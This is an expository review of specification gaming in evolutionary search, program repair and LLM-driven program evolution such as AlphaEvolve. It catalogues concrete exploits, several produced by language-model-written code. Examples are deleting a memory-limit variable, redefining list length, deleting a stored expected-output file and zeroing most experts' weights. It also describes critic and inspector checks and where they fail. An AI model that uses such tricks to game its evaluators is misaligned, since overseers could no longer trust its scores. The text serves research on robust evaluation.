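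Even among the real oscillators, a few stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, circuits had used the oscilloscope measuring them as a connection to ground, and failed without it. These circuits did what Layzell wanted, but only under the narrow conditions in which they had evolved.

The best-known case is a circuit that Thompson evolved to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone (*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, 1996). He used a chip whose small logic cells can be rewired by software, and evolved the circuit in a 10-by-10 corner of its cells, without a clock or external timing components. The evaluator played ten half-second tones and measured the difference between the average output voltages for the two frequencies.

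Thompson had to correct the score before this worked. An earlier version checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold between a digital 0 and 1, and experiments using it failed. Quirks in the voltage measurement also gave a small score to useless circuits that passed the input straight to the output, and evolution got stuck on these circuits until he recalibrated the formula to score them zero. With these changes, a run of two to three weeks produced a circuit of 32 cells that appeared perfect. Some of the cells had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson held them at a constant value.

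Lehman and colleagues write that the circuit worked only at the temperature of the laboratory and relied on peculiarities of one chip. Thompson's measurements show a weaker dependence on both. The circuit worked perfectly over the 10°C range in which it had evolved, and its output became unsteady at 23.5°C and 43°C. When he copied it to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent. Another member of the final population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The circuit also worked less well on a second chip of the same type.

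Thompson's proposed fix changed only the training environment. He planned to score each candidate on its performance across about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. He didn't promise success, because no set of chips could cover every combination of conditions.

### Why some repairs lasted

Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, describes what usually happens. An intuitive score leads to a result that makes sense only in hindsight, and the experimenter patches the score, which may allow another exploit. Patching is much easier than getting the score right in advance, because the experimenter has to rule out one observed behaviour instead of everything a search might find. In a simulation, a failed attempt also wastes little beyond time and effort.

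The fixes that lasted removed the cause of the unintended high scores. Randomising the order of food and poison removed every pattern in it, including any the researchers hadn't noticed. Letting Sims's creatures collapse before the test began removed the advantage of a tall starting pose. Krčah changed which part of the body he measured, but a long body still helped. The physicists ruled out one impossible arrangement of atoms, but their model was still wrong about others. Ofria's random inputs failed because a mutant still needed to pass only one test. He succeeded once he measured copying rates in the environment where the organisms lived.

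Somebody has to notice these failures, because the score does not show them. Krčah's tenfold improvement looked like a success until he watched the creatures, and Feldt became suspicious only because good results had come too quickly. Lehman and colleagues advise practitioners to look at their evolved solutions regularly and to search for loopholes as an adversary would. Looking is enough to catch a creature that falls over instead of jumping, but the food-and-poison networks made the right choices, and only a closer analysis showed how they did it.

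Ellefsen's experiment is good evidence that specification can be the obstacle, because the same kind of network and the same score gave a useless result with one order of objects and not with another. But the encoding also affects which high-scoring behaviour evolves. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light and expected them to steer smoothly, but many of the robots spun their way there. They found that a very large share of possible genomes produce spinning, while smooth steering needs a delicate balance of settings. Spinning was a legitimate solution, and in some ways a better one. If far more genomes produce toppling than walking, Sims's creatures may have toppled for a similar reason, and a different encoding could have changed the outcome without changing the score.

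### Knowledge that experts don't write down

Some scores fail because they omit requirements that every expert takes for granted. One evolved lens system met the formal specification and was twice as good as the best designs in an earlier paper, but one lens was more than 20 metres thick. Marc Schoenauer tried to infer the structure of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions, using a standard geological criterion as the score. The best-scoring layouts were chaotic piles of angular rocks. An expert said nobody with even "the smallest experience in seismic data" could take them for a solution.

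No optical engineer would propose a 20-metre lens, so nobody had needed a rule against one. An expert can reject a bad design on sight without having stated the reason. Building that knowledge into a score means listing in advance everything an expert would reject, and it is unclear when that list would be complete. Lehman wrote in 2019 that the field had no procedure for specifying a fitness function that includes all the relevant background knowledge.

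The difficulty is easy to exaggerate, though. In the 1990s, professional designers told Peter Bentley that evolution could not invent even a table, partly because nobody could write a meaningful fitness function for one. He wrote several simple ones, which checked whether the top was flat, whether the table stayed upright with a weight on it, and whether it was light enough to carry. Evolution produced several working designs from random starting points, and one of the tables was still in use almost two decades later. Designing a table takes less unstated knowledge than geology does, and a few measurements covered most of it.

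### What anecdotes can establish

A single well-documented case proves that a failure can happen. If the experimenter traced the cause, the case also shows how it happened, and a successful repair adds to the evidence for that explanation. For example, randomising the order of objects ended the food-and-poison trick, which confirmed that the alternation had been responsible. The explanation of the radio is less certain. Bird and Layzell inferred it from the weak, unsteady signals and the circuits' sensitivity, and they write that it "seems" to be what happened.

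The collections can't show how often such failures occur, because contributors sent in stories they thought worth telling and the organisers kept about a third of them. Nobody knows how many experiments lie behind the 90 submissions, or how many of those experiments had a sound score from the start. Lehman and colleagues say that a mismatch between what researchers meant to select and what they did select is "likely the most common way" that evolution surprises them, and Lehman says nearly all practitioners have met it. Both claims are impressions based on long experience rather than counts. Dharna and colleagues go further and say their cases demonstrate that unexpected behaviour is "commonplace in modern AI", but 26 chosen cases can't establish how common it is.

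Ordinary research papers probably make specification look easier than it is, because researchers usually describe the experiment that worked, and an exploit found along the way can look like their own mistake. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying how often researchers are surprised, which would help but would miss any exploit that nobody noticed.

The selection also makes these collections a poor guide to whether specification is harder than the rest of the search. When a run stalls because the encoding is bad or the computer is too slow, the score stops rising and nothing surprising happens. A call for surprising anecdotes would therefore bring in few such failures, even if they were much more common than exploits.

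## Experiments on programs evolved against test cases

Researchers can use programs evolved against test cases to measure how often a high score goes with a bad result. They can score the programs on one set of cases, then count how many of the winners also pass a held-out set.

### From test cases to a score

In genetic programming, the candidates are programs, and mutation and crossover work on pieces of code. Each test case has an input and a way to judge the output. The evaluator runs every program on every case and records an error, which may be the distance between the program's answer and the right one, or 0 for right and 1 for wrong. The traditional fitness function adds up the errors, and selection favours programs with the lowest totals.

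The total doesn't show which cases a program got right. Suppose three programs have these errors on four cases:

| Program | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| C | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 18 |

A solves the first half of the problem and C solves the second. B solves nothing, but it has the lowest total. If the three are equally common and each parent is the best of seven programs drawn at random, B is chosen 94 per cent of the time. In a population of 1,000, A and C would almost certainly be gone after a second round of selection, so crossover could no longer combine their halves of the solution.

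### Lexicase selection

Lee Spector, Thomas Helmuth and others developed an alternative, lexicase selection, which never adds the errors up. It chooses each parent as follows:

1. Put the whole population in a pool and shuffle the test cases.
2. Take the first case and remove every program whose error on it is above the lowest in the pool.
3. If several programs are left, repeat step 2 with the next case. If the cases run out, choose one of the remaining programs at random.

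The test cases are shuffled again before the next parent is chosen. In the example, if case 1 or 2 comes first, A has the only zero and immediately becomes the parent. If case 3 or 4 comes first, C becomes the parent for the same reason. A and C each have a probability of one half of being chosen, and B is never chosen.

Whether this is an improvement depends on what the programs do. Suppose the right answers are 0, 0, 9 and 9. A could always answer 0, and C could always answer 9. B could answer 4 to the first two cases and 5 to the last two, making it the only one of the three that responds to its input. The errors alone don't distinguish this situation from one where A and C have each solved half the problem.

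Lexicase can also pass over a program that is nearly right. A fourth program with errors (1,1,1,1) would have a total error of only 4, but it would never be selected as a parent while A and C were in the population. A variant called epsilon-lexicase deals with this by treating errors within a small margin of the best as equal. With a margin of 1, the fourth program would be selected every time, because it stays in the pool on every case while A and C each drop out on two.

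### Results on benchmark problems

Helmuth and Spector published a suite of 29 benchmark problems in 2015 to compare such methods, and a second suite followed in 2021. The problems in the first suite come from introductory textbooks and programming competitions, and *Probabilistic Lexicase Selection* (2023) describes them as being at about the level of a beginner programmer. The two suites include problems such as finding a greatest common divisor and working out the Scrabble score of a word.

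*Lexicase Selection of Specialists* (2019) used eight of the 29 problems and the usual strict standard of success. Each run evolved a population of 1,000 programs for up to 300 generations, so it could score about 300,000 programs. Each run had its own randomly generated training cases and a larger set of unseen ones, and it succeeded only if it produced a program that passed every training case and then every unseen case. By that standard, genetic programming with lexicase had solved some of the problems in more than 75 of 100 runs and others in about 25.

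Lexicase did better than tournament selection on both suites, according to *Lexicase Selection Parameter Analysis* (2024). Greater diversity may explain the difference, since in program synthesis, populations under lexicase contain more distinct patterns of errors than populations under tournament selection, and so more partial solutions to build on.

This is good evidence that a summed score can hinder the search for a solution, since both methods can use the same test cases and differ only in how they use the errors to choose parents. But it doesn't show that removing this obstacle takes much work, because the same lexicase code works for any problem with separate test cases, and the designer can use it without learning anything new about the problem.

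The problems still vary in difficulty when the encoding changes. *Probabilistic Lexicase Selection* used seven of them and reports that they cover a range of difficulty in three genetic programming systems that build programs differently.

### Testing on a sample of the cases

Running every program on every case takes a lot of computation. Down-sampled lexicase uses a new sample of the cases in each generation. Using a tenth of the cases allows ten times as many generations for the same number of program runs. Helmuth and Spector have reported that down-sampling helps to solve problems.

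A sample may leave out a rare but necessary kind of case. If five cases out of 100 check how a program handles an empty list, a random sample of ten will miss all five in 58 per cent of generations. In those generations, programs that handle empty lists correctly get no advantage in score over those that don't.

*Informed Down-Sampled Lexicase Selection* (2023) tested choosing more productive training cases instead of sampling them at random. It compared informed samples, random samples and the full set on eight problems, and repeated every experiment in two systems to check that the findings didn't depend on how programs were represented. On many problems, the number of training cases seems to matter little. *Lexicase Selection Parameter Analysis* cites a 2022 study that found it had only a minimal effect in grammar-guided genetic programming, where a formal grammar limits which programs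 can appear.

The debate over lexicase selection has continued. *Was Tournament Selection All We Ever Needed?* (2025) critically examines the method and whether tournament selection, which is older, would have been enough.

### How GenProg repairs a program

The benchmark problems come with test cases meant for evolving programs. Automated program repair is a harder trial of the method because it often has to rely on tests that developers wrote for their own use. *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* (Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2009) introduced GenProg, the best-known evolutionary repair system.

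GenProg starts from a faulty program and two kinds of test. The program passes the positive tests, which represent behaviour it should keep, and fails the negative tests, which expose the fault. A candidate's fitness is a weighted sum of the tests it passes. GenProg discards candidates that don't compile or that pass no tests. The search stops when a candidate passes every test, and GenProg then removes any changes that the tests don't require.

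To keep the search manageable, GenProg concentrates its changes on statements that run during a negative test, especially those that don't run during a positive one. It can delete a statement, swap it with another, or insert one from elsewhere in the same program, but it can't create new statements. The rationale is that a program missing a check in one place often performs it correctly somewhere else.

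Weimer and colleagues illustrate this with a short program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. If the first number is zero, the program prints the right answer and then loops forever. The negative test requires it to print 55 and stop when given 0 and 55. GenProg fixes the fault by inserting a copy of the program's own exit instruction just after the instruction that prints the answer.

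A much worse patch, which prints the second number and exits whatever the input, also passes the negative test. Given 1071 and 1029, it prints 1029 instead of 21, so a positive test with those two numbers is enough to reject it. For a larger program, the positive tests have to cover all the behavior users want to keep.

### Repairs that satisfied only the tests

The sorting program that "repaired" itself by always returning an empty list was one of several such results. Weimer (2013) listed others from GenProg's development in the keynote *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*. One early subject was a small web server with a security hole in its handling of POST requests, which browsers use to send data. The five positive tests only fetched pages, and GenProg's fix removed the POST feature. Weimer says that adding a sixth test produced a high-quality repair.

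Another evaluator compared a program's output with the correct output, stored in a text file that candidates could change. One candidate deleted the file and printed nothing, so the comparison found no difference. Lehman and colleagues add that once the file was gone, the other candidates in the population also got perfect scores, even if they were broken.

One GenProg evaluator limited processor time to stop programs that would never finish. Some candidates then evolved to sleep forever. A sleeping program uses no processor time, so these candidates never reached the limit.

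A patch that always crashed registered as a pass because GenProg and the test software of the PHP programming language interpreted the exit code, the number a program returns when it ends, differently. Weimer advises people who write tests to ask whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass them. For example, a program that prints nothing passes a test that only checks that some forbidden text is absent from the output.

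### Counting the correct patches

Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues reported in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (2012) that GenProg had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in real programs at a cost of $8 each. For *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues downloaded the patches and compared each patched program's output with the correct output on the original test inputs. They then analysed the patches that passed to see whether each had removed the defect.

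| | Patches | Defects covered |
|---|---|---|
| Reported as repairs | 414 | 55 |
| Correct output on all the test inputs | 110 | 18 |
| Correct repair | 5 | 2 |

Most of the reported patches failed on the inputs used to accept them, because many tests did not check the output. For libtiff, an image file library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only whether the program exited without signalling an error, so GenProg accepted 137 libtiff patches that gave wrong outputs. The PHP test script was itself written in PHP and ran on the patched version of the language, so a bad patch could interfere with its own test.

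Of the 110 patches that gave the right outputs, 104 amounted to deleting a piece of the program or making it return early. Qi and colleagues describe a common pattern in which the failing test is the only one that uses a certain feature. Removing the feature stops the failure without making any other test fail. One such patch removed a faulty safety check from libtiff and reopened a security hole that could let a remote attacker run arbitrary code.

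Many of the patches only deleted functionality. This led to the development of Kali, a simpler system that systematically removes functionality and makes no other changes. It was expected to do at least as well as GenProg. Kali found patches that passed all the tests for 27 defects, compared with 18 for GenProg's evolutionary search, and correct patches for three, compared with two.

Qi and colleagues also count 36 of the 105 cases as deliberate changes to what a program does rather than bug fixes. The expected behaviour was still clear in each case, and they wrote a new test to expose each incorrect patch that had passed the original tests, so their count of incorrect patches doesn't rest on opinion alone.

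### Better tests produced no patches

A failure of specification, in which the best-scoring candidates are not what anyone wanted, does not seem to fully explain these results, because better tests did not lead to better patches. Qi and colleagues corrected the test software, added tests that exposed the bad patches, and reran GenProg with the same random seeds wherever it had produced an incorrect patch. It found 13 new patches for two of the defects, all of them wrong. After they added two more tests to rule these out, GenProg found no patches.

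One of the two possible reasons they offer is that GenProg couldn't have written the correct patches with any fitness function. The candidates that a later system, SPR, can generate include correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but GenProg could generate only three of those patches. This supports the rival view that the difficulty lies in variation and representation.

The other reason is that partial repairs usually scored no higher than the original program. Most of the defects had a single failing test, so selection could not guide the search toward a complete patch, which had to appear by chance. RSRepair, which replaced evolution with random search, reportedly found patches faster than GenProg and with fewer trials.

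The repair system Prophet did better, correctly patching 14 of the defects. It learns what successful human patches look like from a large collection of changes to open-source programs, and ranks its candidates accordingly. In effect, this adds a term to the score for knowledge that the tests leave out. But Prophet must also be able to generate patches that GenProg can't, so its success doesn't show whether the ranking or the additional patches mattered more.

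### Programs with two sets of tests

In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment than Qi and colleagues, who studied large programs with uneven tests. They used 998 faulty versions of six short C programs, submitted by about 200 students in an introductory programming course. Each program had two independent sets of tests. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's requirements, and the researchers generated the other with a tool that looks for inputs to exercise every branch of a correct solution.

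GenProg tried to repair the 778 programs that failed at least one of the instructor's tests, using either all of those tests or random subsets of them. It made 20 attempts for each program and subset, and patched 466 programs at least once. Each patch by definition passed all the tests GenProg had been given, but on the held-back tests the median patch passed 75.0 per cent and the mean was 68.7 per cent. Smith and colleagues give these pass rates rather than a count of correct patches, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the five in 414, but they do show that patches that passed every test in one set often failed some in another.

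GenProg's patches did better on the held-back set when it had a larger share of the instructor's tests. The source of the tests also mattered. Results were much worse when the researchers swapped the two sets, using the generated tests to guide the repair and the instructor's tests to evaluate it.

One example is a program meant to return the middle of three numbers. GenProg's patch added a rule that returns the third number if the second is smaller than the first. Only one of the six generated tests has a second number smaller than the first, and in that test the third number happens to be the correct answer. The patched program passes all six tests, but given 6, 2 and 8, it returns 8 instead of 6. The original faulty program passed six of the instructor's seven tests, and the patched one passed five.

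Two possible remedies had little effect. GenProg cuts each patch down to its essential changes, but this made no measurable difference to how well it did on unseen tests. On the program synthesis benchmarks, by contrast, *Lexicase Selection of Specialists* reports that simplifying evolved programs makes them more likely to pass unseen cases. One likely reason for the difference is that a wrong patch is often already minimal, as when it only deletes code. Smith and colleagues also ran several patches for the same bug and took the most common answer, but for GenProg this was no better than using a single patch.

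### The replies, and how researchers check patches now

GenProg's developers had conceded part of the criticism in advance. Weimer said in 2013 that a repair can be no better than the weaker of the repair technique and the test suite, and urged researchers to measure the quality of their test suites. Claire Le Goues, who had worked on GenProg from the start, took part in the study by Smith and colleagues, which found that GenProg's patches often fit their tests too closely.

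In partial defence of GenProg, that study also found that the students' own fixes did not differ significantly from GenProg's on the held-back tests. The students had worked under similar conditions, since they learned only how many of the instructor's tests they had passed. Novices who work towards a test score can introduce the same kind of flaw. We can infer little about professionals from this comparison, though. Qi and colleagues found that developers' patches for the 105 defects were typically correct, and argue that weak tests can be adequate for people who understand the program and want it to work.

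Weimer was more optimistic about extra tests, which he presents as the solution for both the web server and the sorting program. Smith and colleagues' results partly support him, since GenProg's patches improved when it had more of the instructor's tests. But Qi and colleagues examined the 11 defects in two early GenProg papers and judged the patches correct for only two of the defects, both in demonstration programs of fewer than 30 lines. That casts some doubt on the web-server repair, and on whether adding tests is enough for programs of realistic size.

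Repair researchers now commonly call a patch that passes the tests "plausible" and look for further evidence before calling it correct. They may run tests the repair system never had, generate new ones, compare the patch with the developer's fix, or read it by hand. Some have checked patches against formal specifications, which state mathematically what a program must do. By 2024, others were publishing tools built mainly to assess whether patches are correct.

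Each of these checks has a limit. Held-back tests can have the same gaps as the original tests, and a developer's fix exists only for bugs that somebody has already solved. Formal specifications would give the most certainty, but few programs have them. As a rough indication, Smith and colleagues report that in March 2014 only 43 of the 4,685 Python-related packages in the Debian operating system depended on the most popular Python library for writing them.

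## Reports from users of program evolution driven by language models

GenProg could delete, swap and copy statements but not write new ones, so it could not produce many correct patches, however good the tests were. Newer systems make changes with a language model, which can write new code. If variation had been the main obstacle, people who use these systems should have little left to do.

Most people who have reported on this work built the system they describe or had early access to it. They have a reason to stress how easy it is to use, so their accounts of its failures are better evidence than their accounts of its convenience.

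### How FunSearch and AlphaEvolve work

The user gives AlphaEvolve a simple program and marks the section it may change. AlphaEvolve then repeatedly picks some of the better programs so far, puts their code into a prompt with the user's description of the problem, and asks a language model for a changed version. The evaluator scores the new program, and the system can use high-scoring programs in later prompts. FunSearch, its predecessor, used the same loop on a smaller scale.

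Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner explain in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* why evolving programs can beat simpler methods. Their example is finding a graph with 50 vertices and as many edges as possible, but no triangles or cycles of length four. A local search adds or removes one edge at a time, and tends to get stuck at an irregular graph that no small change improves. FunSearch instead evolves short programs that generate graphs. Calling a language model takes far more computation than changing an edge, so FunSearch often tries thousands or millions of times fewer candidates. But the best graph for this problem has a short description as code, and most of the irregular ones probably don't, so a search among short programs may avoid them.

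The four used AlphaEvolve in what they call search mode when they only wanted a good construction and didn't need to understand how the program found it. In this mode, each evolved program is a search method that gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far. Its score is that of the best construction it finds. One slow call to the language model can therefore lead to millions of quick trials. Search mode changes what the genome encodes but not the goal, and they report much better results with it than with evolving constructions directly.

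AlphaEvolve's developers compare the two systems as follows:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code that evolves | One Python function of up to 10–20 lines | A whole file of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Programs requested from the model | Millions | Thousands |
| Language model | Small, with no benefit from larger ones | Benefits from the strongest models |
| Contents of the prompt | Earlier solutions only | Extensive context and feedback |
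| Evaluation | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Can take hours, in parallel, on specialised chips |
| Scores | One | Several at once |

The first four rows of the table concern variation and representation. The large drop from millions of samples to thousands supports the view that these limited the search. The last two rows concern what the user can specify. AlphaEvolve accepts slower, more realistic evaluators and more than one goal. The table describes typical behaviour, not an experiment on a shared problem, so it can't show how much each change contributed.

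*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison. Two systems had to place 26 circles in a unit square without overlaps to maximize the sum of their radii. Both used the same language model and the same budget of 40 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). In OpenEvolve, an open-source reimplementation of AlphaEvolve, the model writes each new program in a single reply. OpenEvolve produced about 1,500 programs, and the best sum was 2.541. In Vesper, the paper's own system, the model can run its code, read the errors and revise before submitting. Vesper produced about 450 programs and reached 2.636, slightly above the best human result of 2.634. Both systems had the same goal, so the improvement came from better variation. The evidence is thin, with one problem and two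 runs per condition, but the gap is large.

The choice of model also matters more on harder problems. Georgiev and colleagues found that a cheap model could beat the published record on one inequality for a few dollars, although it needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one. On a harder problem, the cheap model never reached the most elaborate constructions.

Language models can also use information that a single score leaves out. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, applied three open-source systems to ten problems in computer performance. One problem was to schedule jobs on cheap cloud machines that the provider can withdraw at any time. When the prompt included only the overall cost, the evolved policy cut costs by 7.7 per cent. Adding the five worst scenarios to the prompt raised the saving to 13.0 per cent. A full breakdown of every scenario gave a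 saving of only 10.2 per cent, which the researchers attribute to overfitting.

### A few hours of preparation

In November 2025, Georgiev and his co-authors reported testing AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. It matched the best known results in most cases and improved on them in several. Preparing a problem usually took up to a few hours, and they expect an equivalent traditional setup would typically take significantly longer. They also list the problems where AlphaEvolve fell short, including some they tried only briefly, so their report is less skewed toward successes than most.

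They still call the choice of evaluator critical. One problem was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another. The obvious score, the number of cylinders that touch, gives two cylinders that nearly touch no more credit than two that are far apart. A continuous score based on the distances between cylinders worked better and faster, so changing only the score fixed a no-path failure.

Partial credit can also pull the search towards near misses. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Alex Bäuerle, Adam Connors and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a mathematician who wanted a small number of flat cuts that together sliced every edge of a figure. A score that counted only complete solutions gave AlphaEvolve too little guidance. The natural fix was to reward slicing most of the edges, but the mathematician warned that slicing 99 per cent of them was very different from slicing them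 all. The developers suggested partial credit with a heavy penalty for each missed edge, so that the search could explore incomplete solutions while still favouring complete ones.

Some evaluators in the study of 67 problems leaked, meaning that they accepted invalid solutions. One cause was checking a condition such as "this function is never negative" at a finite number of points. For example, an evaluator that tests a function only at multiples of 1/1000 between 0 and 1 would accept cos(2000πx), which equals 1 at all of these points but −1 halfway between them. One repair is to limit how steep the function can be. If its slope stays between −L and L and the test points are h apart, the function can fall at most Lh/2 below its value at the nearest test point. A function that is above Lh/2 at every test point therefore can't be negative between them.

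Georgiev and his co-authors also found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem. One example is the search for small Nikodym sets. A Nikodym set in a finite grid of q² points is a set such that every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out only about q log q points. The researchers ran it again, telling it that a set could leave out about q^(3/2) points but not how to construct one. It immediately found much smaller sets, and eventually some that left out about q^(3/2) points.

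The scoring function was the same in both runs, so the hint improved the variation, not the specification. Writing the hint still required someone to know what was possible. Hints can also do harm. When Cheng and colleagues suggested processing database transactions in batches, the search settled on inferior designs. Without the suggestion, it found a policy that was 30 per cent faster.

### Eleven attempts at one specification

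Gergely Bérczi's report of February 2026, *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic*, concerns singularities, which are points where the set of solutions to some polynomial equations isn't smooth, such as a point where a curve crosses itself. Mathematicians remove singularities with an operation called a blow-up, which they may have to repeat many times. To prove that the process ends, they look for a ranking function, a measure of complexity that falls with each blow-up and can't fall forever. They have such functions for equations over ordinary numbers. Nobody has found one for arithmetic modulo a prime in four or more dimensions, where the known measures sometimes rise for a while before they fall.

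Bérczi built a simplified simulator of the process and computed 26 measurements for each singularity. AlphaEvolve had to combine these into a rank that decreased within a limited number of steps, and the score penalised violations. He ran about eleven experiments, each lasting three hours to two days, and revised the setup after each one. He found that his first benchmark was too broad, so he narrowed it to a family of singularities in four dimensions, modulo 3.

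In the first few runs, some ranking functions used information about time. Bérczi gives the example of the number of pieces that earlier blow-ups had added to the solution set. This number acts as a clock, so a rank that counts down as the number rises will always fall, whether or not the singularity is getting simpler. Bérczi restricted the inputs and added a test to check that identical inputs always give identical outputs.

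He then got a function with no violations on 71 singularities. But its values were continuous, and a continuous rank can fall forever, as in 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, so a perfect score didn't imply that the process would end. He changed the specification to require discrete values and got another function with no violations. He then found a counterexample to a conjecture based on that function, so he enlarged the benchmark to 100 difficult cases, including the counterexamples. A new function passed all 100, and it remains a conjecture that this function works in general.

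Bérczi writes that revising these design choices until they matched the mathematical goal took the most time. He wrote much of the evaluator with the help of language models and then checked and edited the code. Most of the difficulty was in deciding what the code should measure.

### Why the two accounts differ

Most of the 67 problems came with a number to maximise or minimise. For packing equal circles into a unit square, Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, gives a score that takes one line. Given the centres of the circles, the largest possible radius is the smaller of two numbers:

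- the shortest distance from any centre to a side of the square
- half the shortest distance between any two centres.

When the problem is to find a good arrangement, correctly evaluating one is already a result. Nobody had a comparable score for ranking functions, and testing a function on a finite list of singularities cannot show that it works for all of them. Bérczi had to invent the simulator, the measurements and the definition of an acceptable delay, and a mistake in any of these could reward the wrong thing.

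The reports also measure different things. The figure of a few hours covers preparing a problem, while Bérczi includes everything he had to change between runs. He was an early tester working partly outside his expertise. According to Bäuerle and colleagues, Google DeepMind's own specialists had spent many months learning which kinds of problem statement suit AlphaEvolve. The company later built this knowledge into an assistant that drafts the evaluator for new users. A quick setup may therefore rely partly on work done in advance.

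An established conjecture doesn't always come with a usable score either. In his second report, Bérczi used AlphaEvolve on three well-known problems in combinatorics and needed about ten experiments for each. One problem concerned graphs. The labels on a graph's vertices have no mathematical meaning, but a program can come to depend on them, so he evaluated each program on several random relabellings and typically kept its worst score. In another problem, complete success was so rare that he had to add rewards for partial progress.

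Bäuerle and colleagues followed 11 mathematicians who started more than 2,300 experiments in three months, or about 200 each. They typically ran short experiments and corrected the setup before starting runs of several days. Some reruns tested new ideas rather than fixing a bad specification, but one user said it took "a lot of effort to close the loopholes".

Engineers report a range of specification times similar to the mathematicians'. Cheng and colleagues say that specifying a problem takes between a few hours and a few days. For several of their problems, however, they could use simulators from published research, so other people had already done much of the specification.

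Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) had to redesign their training setup in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*. When a language model reads a long prompt, it stores data about every token in a cache, and they wanted a policy for discarding the least useful entries. In their first four rounds, they evolved policies that discarded 12 per cent of the cache, and the score on a standard test rose from 76.9 to 85.5. But when the best policy had to discard 83 per cent, it scored about 40 points below existing methods. The training conditions were too narrow, and more evolution under the same conditions would not have revealed the problem.

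For the fifth round, they changed the training environment to discard 83 per cent and gave the programs a new set of measurements. The redesigned starting program scored about 91.2 before any evolution, and the evolutionary run raised this to 91.4, so nearly all the progress in that round came from people's decisions. The result doesn't clearly favour either side of the argument about specification, because they changed the training conditions and the representation together.

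### Exploits and the checks that would have stopped them

Cheng and colleagues got one of their best results on a load-balancing problem, but the same problem also produced a serious exploit. Some language models consist of many smaller networks called experts, which an operator has to spread over several processors so that no processor is overloaded. The score rewarded an even load. One evolved program assigned zero weight to 97 per cent of the experts, which made the load easy to balance but left the model useless. The evaluator hadn't checked that every expert was still in use, so Cheng and colleagues added a rule that each must have at least one copy.

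They found similar gaps in two other problems. In one, which involved sending data between clouds at the lowest cost, a program cut costs by 90 per cent by leaving out some of the data. The evaluator needed to check that everything had arrived. In the other, a program had to fit language models into the limited memory of several processors. The evolved code deleted the variable that stored the memory limit, caught the resulting error and carried on as if there were no limit. The limit should have been kept where the program couldn't change it.

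Poudel and colleagues describe a case in which a small edit removed the instruction that cut a list of cache entries to the permitted length. The policy then discarded nothing and scored very well, because a model answers more accurately with its full cache. The evaluator had measured answer quality without checking how much of the cache was left. The new evaluator checks the number of entries first and rejects invalid outputs instead of scoring them.

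One mathematician in the study by Bäuerle and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve "created a new class type list in which it updated the meaning of length". A Python program can define its own kind of list and choose what number it returns as the length. An evaluator could prevent this exploit by accepting only Python's built-in lists or by counting the elements itself. Random changes to code would be very unlikely to produce such an exploit, because it requires knowledge of the programming language. Using a language model to generate better variations can therefore make a weak specification fail in new ways.

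The engineers left out checks for requirements that seemed too obvious to state, like the limit on lens thickness in the older anecdotes. A score can also omit a requirement that people know about. In *Harmony Harness*, Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) evolved the software that controls coding agents. When they scored only whether the agents' code worked, the code's security barely improved, so they made security a separate objective.

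### Which remedies address which failures

Held-out tests can reveal when evolved programs are fitted too narrowly to their training cases. Cheng and colleagues found that scheduling policies evolved on one pattern of machine availability did worse on unseen patterns, and that more varied training cases reduced the problem. Guo, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *EPOCH*, froze the final programs from several systems and tested them on 32 new inputs. Their own system's lead over the next best was 0.12 points during development, on a scale normalised across tasks, but only 0.04 on the new inputs. On one task it fell behind by 0.27. The two averages cover different sets of tasks, so the drop in the lead is only a rough measure of overfitting.

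A held-out test that uses the same score has the same gaps, so it would still pass a load balancer that ignores 97 per cent of the experts.

Restricting what the language model can edit protects the evaluator and its settings from tampering. Cheng and colleagues report that exploits were significantly more frequent and harder to spot when the model could rewrite a whole file than when it could make only limited changes. They give examples but no rates. The restriction would have protected the memory limit, but it wouldn't have prevented the load balancer's exploit, because choosing weights for the experts was part of the task. Restricting edits also narrows the search. Cheng and colleagues therefore advise allowing full rewrites when the search needs more varied programs, after removing any code that doesn't need to evolve.

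AlphaEvolve's interface includes a language-model critic that checks the evaluator before a run for weaknesses the developers have seen before, much as Weimer advised test writers to ask whether an empty program could pass. Users can also run their evaluator on a small scale first and look at pictures of the output. Bäuerle and colleagues say that the critic was effective at finding common exploits, but that exploits still often appeared during runs. They don't report how many it caught. Because the critic looks for known weaknesses, it can't be expected to catch a new kind of exploit, such as a redefined list length.

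In Vesper, a second agent inspects each new program, judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the score, and keeps suspected exploits from becoming parents. When the stronger of two language models wrote the programs, the inspector flagged about 8 per cent of them in one setup and 17 per cent in another. It flagged none from the weaker model. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models produce more exploits. That is plausible, but they tested only two models on one task, and the inspector was always the weaker model, so it may have missed exploits that it would have written itself.

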